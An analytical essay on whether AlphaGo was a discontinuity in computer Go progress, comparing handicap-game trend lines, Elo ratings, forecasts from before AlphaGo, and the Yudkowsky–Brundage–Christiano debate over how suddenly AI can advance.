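The remedy is called dynamic komi. Before the program records the result of a playout, it subtracts some points from its own score, as if it had to win by 40 points instead of one. About half the playouts are then losses, so good moves again have clearly higher win rates than bad ones. The program has to lower the target as the game goes on, or it would take risks to win by a margin it doesn't need. It can do this on a fixed schedule, or adjust the target whenever its win rate moves too far from 50%. A program that is far behind can add points to its score instead, since it would otherwise start playing desperate moves. Baudiš tested several versions. In a follow-up note, Althöfer also discusses dynamic komi set by a human operator.

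If slack play hurt programs more at nine stones than at four, the Kim game makes MoGo look weaker than it was, and the line from Kim to Takemiya is too steep. The American Go E-Journal raised the concern that four extra stones let Zen avoid fights. If Zen would have done worse in an even game, 5.5 dan is too high, which also makes the line too steep. Both problems make the early dates in the table less believable.

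Slack play also makes it hard to judge a program by its moves. After Zen beat Ida Atsushi 8p with four stones in February 2016, a British 4 dan looked through the game and found it dull, with none of the sharp attacks Zen was then making on KGS. He guessed that the handicap was too big and that Zen had conceded whatever it could without losing.

### What people predicted

Forecasts made before AlphaGo differ about as much as the dates in the table. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected several in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years. That was a fair reading of the evidence, since on Wedd's scale the line from the Kim game to Zen's win over Hayashi in August 2011 reaches 9 dan in mid-2016. Brundage adds that Yamashita would probably have chosen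 a later date after seeing the rise in KGS ranks slow.

Coulom, Crazy Stone's author, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take another ten years, which is later than any date in the table, even those that include the stall. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that a program would be better than any human within five years.

Brundage is right that these few remarks don't amount to an expert consensus. He also mentions a meeting of game AI researchers, about a year before AlphaGo's first win became public, where people generally agreed that progress would speed up if Google or a similar organization made a serious effort. This is the most useful of these forecasts because it included a development that could break the trend.

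Programmers weren't sure what to do next. Müller (2015), in slides on the main challenges for computer Go, warned that his list was personal and that there was "no broad consensus". One of the newer ideas was to train a neural network to predict strong players' moves. Lee and colleagues report that two teams did this independently in December 2014. Clark and Storkey's network predicted the expert's move 41 to 44% of the time and DeepMind's 55%, compared with about 35% for Coulom's patterns in 2007. But the networks were slow, and it wasn't yet clear how much they would help a program that also had to search.

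Go players on the forums had moved their guesses to later dates as the programs stalled. In March 2012, just after the Takemiya match, one person replying in Ingo Althöfer's thread *Provocative Question* estimated that programs were at least five years from the level of top professionals. In June 2015, phillip1882 asked in a poll when computers would reach 9 dan, without saying which kind. Only three of the 21 voters chose 2020, the earliest option, while eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later. One person who said 2030 had been impressed by what they thought was a program's win over Cho at three stones, until someone pointed out that Cho had won.

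Another member of the thread refused to give a date. He argued that Go programs had jumped in strength whenever someone found a new method, such as MCTS, and had then improved slowly until that method stopped producing gains. He thought getting from 6 dan to the level of the top professionals would take another jump, which might come from a neural network that suggested moves for MCTS to choose between. The poll closed on 3 October 2015, two days before AlphaGo began its match against Fan Hui.

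## Was AlphaGo a discontinuity?

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, 4–1. The win over Lee was zero to six years ahead of the trend in the handicap games. AI Impacts, a research group that studies sudden jumps in technology, counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of trend. AlphaGo's jump appears larger in DeepMind's own ratings, where it exceeds ten years if measured against the slowest trend.

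### What AlphaGo added to tree search

AlphaGo still used MCTS, but it used two neural networks for much of what earlier programs had done with playouts and hand-coded knowledge. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how DeepMind trained the networks.

The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. It learned from 29.4 million positions in KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan, and at its best it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor the moves that won. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program ranked 2 dan on KGS.

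The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, is the evaluation function that Go programmers had never managed to write. DeepMind first tried training it on complete human games, but it mostly memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and have the same winner. The team solved this by training it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

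In the selection step, AlphaGo replaced UCT's bonus with one that depends on the policy network. Each move gets the score

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves at that position, and c is a constant. Moves that a strong player would consider get a large bonus at first, so the search spends little time on the others. At a new position, AlphaGo runs one quick playout and averages the result with the value network's estimate.

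DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts switched off. With playouts alone, its Elo rating was 1,457. Adding the policy network raised it to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. The policy network raised the rating more than the value network did, whichever was added first. It was also the less original of the two, since other teams were already training networks to predict moves.

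### How far ahead of the other programs was it?

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo in a tournament against the best commercial and free programs, with five seconds a move. They anchored the scale to Fan Hui's professional rating. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later used almost the same scale to rate the version that beat Lee Sedol. The version that played Fan is rated 3,144 there and 3,140 in the earlier paper.

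| Player | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui 2p | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone with four stones | 32 CPUs | 2,526 |
| Zen with four stones | 8 CPUs | 2,413 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |

A gap of 230 points, which Silver and colleagues equate with roughly one amateur dan on KGS, means that the stronger player wins about 79% of the time. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs. When it gave them four stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. White kept the normal komi in these games, so the handicap was worth three free moves, compared with three and a half in an ordinary four-stone game.

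The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on a large cluster and was rated 250 points, or about one dan, above the single-machine version. Fan Hui lost all five formal games, which gave each player an hour, but won two of the five faster informal games, which allowed 30 seconds a move.

### What AI Impacts measures

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point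 well outside any plausible continuation.

The investigation covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Two of the completed case studies are about AI, and neither found a jump that large. One covers the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covers AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, but that study had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

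AI Impacts has not completed a case study of Go, so it shouldn't be cited as having concluded that AlphaGo was or wasn't a discontinuity. Its page *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, before 1987, to better than the best human, in 2017. That estimate is compatible with a sudden jump near the end.

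### How many years early?

To apply the same method to the handicap games, we have to pick a past trend, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves that choice to judgement. The table uses three of the lines from the handicap games, each ending at 5.5 dan. On the same scale, a program that beats a 9p without a handicap is at about 9 dan.

| Trend between wins over | Ranks a year | If AlphaGo was 9 dan | If it was 10 dan | Strength needed for a ten-year jump |
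|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (2008) and Ishida (2013) | 1.2 | On time | 1 year early | 20.5 dan |
| Kim (2008) and Cho (2015) | 0.8 | 3 years early | 5 years early | 14.4 dan |
| Chou (2009) and Cho (2015) | 0.5 | 6 years early | 8 years early | 10.9 dan |

The "on time" result is the hardest to defend because it leaves out the stall of 2014 and 2015. AlphaGo was about four years ahead of the average rate of progress since 1991.

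A trend starting in 2012 can't be used to measure how early AlphaGo came, because the programs' best result was no better three years later. With a rate of progress of zero, any improvement would count as infinitely early. Three years is also too short a period to treat as a trend.

AlphaGo was probably closer to 10 dan than 9 when it played Lee. Brundage put Lee's level at around 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, about 240 points below the version he faced. With that gap, AlphaGo would be expected to win four games out of five, as it did. Lee's win in the fourth game is a good reason not to rate AlphaGo much higher. After the second game, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that AlphaGo's games might only look even to humans, but he later added a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) conceding that the way AlphaGo lost game four at least partly invalidated the post.

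On the slowest trend line, a ten-year jump would have required AlphaGo to be about two stones stronger than a 9p, and on the middle line more than five. This threshold is high because Go programs were improving so quickly. At 0.8 ranks a year, ten years of progress is eight ranks, the distance from an amateur 1 dan to a 9p.

The win over Fan Hui was much less of an outlier. His rank of 2p counts as 6⅔ dan, a little over one rank above the best handicap results, so the win came less than two years early even on the slowest trend line. Most of the jump on this scale came in the five months between the two matches, when AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points.

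### Elo makes the jump bigger

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was 1,810 points above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per rank, that is a gap of nearly eight ranks, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 on the handicap scale. If programs had been gaining 0.8 ranks a year, AlphaGo was about nine years ahead of the trend. If they had been gaining 0.5, it was about 15 years ahead, well past AI Impacts' threshold.

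The two scales give roughly similar strengths for the professionals but different ones for Crazy Stone. Its four-stone wins imply a strength of 5.5 dan. In DeepMind's ratings, it is 979 points below Fan Hui, or a bit over four ranks, which would make it 2 or 3 dan.

That is probably too low. Crazy Stone had five seconds a move in DeepMind's tournament, compared with 25 against Ishida. Fan Hui didn't play Crazy Stone there, so the estimated gap between them depends entirely on how each did against AlphaGo, and Fan Hui played only ten games. AlphaGo may also have been especially good at beating MCTS programs. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo did better against Crazy Stone and Zen at four stones than the 9p players did in the Densei-sen, even though its rating was slightly below Fan Hui's.

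On the other hand, 5.5 dan is probably too high, as Crazy Stone's loss to Dickhut in 2014 suggests. If Crazy Stone was 4 dan and AlphaGo was 10 dan, the jump was equal to about six years of progress on the middle trend line and eleven on the slowest. So a ten-year jump is possible, but only with both the slowest trend and a low estimate of the earlier programs.

Converting Elo into stones adds more uncertainty. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), one member said the common rule that 100 points equal one rank breaks down "all over the place". In DeepMind's handicap games, three free moves were worth about 600 points to Crazy Stone and 525 to Zen, or 175 to 200 a move. That is fairly close to 230, so the conversion is probably not the main problem.

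### Other programs were getting neural networks too

Like AlphaGo, Facebook's Go program darkforest improved quickly in late 2015. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu released it on KGS that August. The first version chose its moves with a neural network and no search, and reached about 1 dan. A later version, which learned to predict the next three moves instead of one, held a steady 3 dan. Tian and Zhu then combined that network with MCTS to make darkfmcts3, which held 5 dan (*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, 2015).

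That fast rise only brought darkfmcts3 level with the older programs. It won one of two four-stone games against a Korean 6p, which fits a strength of about 4.5 dan. In the January 2016 KGS tournament it came third, behind Zen and DolBaram, after losing a winning position against Zen because of a bug in its time management. Zen had briefly reached 7 dan that January, and later in 2016 it won a match 3–1 against Lukas Krämer, a 6 dan, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page.

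These results suggest that the stall was ending anyway, but they don't show that anyone else was close to beating Lee. Later programs can't show how long it would have taken to beat him without AlphaGo, because from January 2016 their developers could read DeepMind's paper.

DeepMind's own progress is harder to follow. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* considers whether there was also a jump inside the company or a series of weaker attempts that led up to AlphaGo. A few of the steps are public. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that, without search, played about as well as a strong MCTS program. It won only 11% of its games against Pachi, while AlphaGo's policy network later won 85% at the same setting. Progress may therefore have looked smoother from inside DeepMind than from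 outside, but three or four published results over 15 months aren't enough to tell.

### The argument over suddenness

Yudkowsky has used AlphaGo as evidence that AI can improve abruptly. In a passage that Issawiki quotes, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* agrees that the algorithms contained no real breakthrough. Yudkowsky's point is that small changes in technique can produce a big change in results. AlphaGo was above most reasonable versions of the trend in handicap games, so Yudkowsky is right about the direction of the departure.

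The size is another matter. In January 2016 Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend, and credited the observation to DeepMind's paper. What Silver and colleagues wrote is that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away. They cite three works for this, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two came out before MCTS existed, and a decade was too short a forecast for them, if anything. The third is the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess of ten years. None of this is a measurement of the trend. (Yudkowsky hadn't seen AlphaGo coming either, and later admitted to losing money by betting against the speed of its progress.)

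Brundage, writing between the two matches, thought AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", and less than that after allowing for its resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project instead of one or two, and according to the paper, it trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a month. Brundage also noted that the weakest version in DeepMind's hardware tests, which used one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

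The argument about effort is convincing, but the one about hardware is weaker. AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU but 2,738 with two, about 800 points above Crazy Stone. (The hardware tests used two seconds a move, so the comparison with Crazy Stone is rough.) Facebook's darkfmcts3 is a better comparison. It ran on 44 GPUs, more than five times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, but was only about as strong as Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind's methods must account for much of the difference.

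Brundage and Yudkowsky are also partly answering different questions. AI Impacts' definition counts a jump in performance whatever caused it, so a jump caused by a sudden increase in spending is still a discontinuity. Brundage wants to know whether AlphaGo was surprising given the money and people involved, which would require a trend that accounts for both, and nobody had made one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress in 2021, expects big jumps to be rare in fields where many groups already invest heavily. Go was not such a field before AlphaGo because there was little money in a stronger program, so a large company could enter late and pass everyone at once. If a strong Go program had been worth billions, someone would probably have built one earlier, and the rise from amateur to champion would have taken longer. On this view,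 AlphaGo was a jump, and the lack of earlier investment explains it. Yudkowsky would reply that the ingredients were available to everyone and the result still came as a surprise.

In a 2025 online discussion, one participant suggested that Go programs had gone "instantly" from being poor training partners to being far better than any human. Another objected that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than most people who play the game, and that by 2014 it was useful even to players preparing to qualify as professionals. A third gave the usual summary that no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and six months later one beat Lee Sedol. The objector agreed that this was accurate but said it left out the years when programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs. That slightly overrates the programs, which were still losing to such players in 2013 and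 2014. But counting only even games does make the rise look more sudden than it was, because it leaves out progress such as needing four handicap stones to beat a professional instead of nine.
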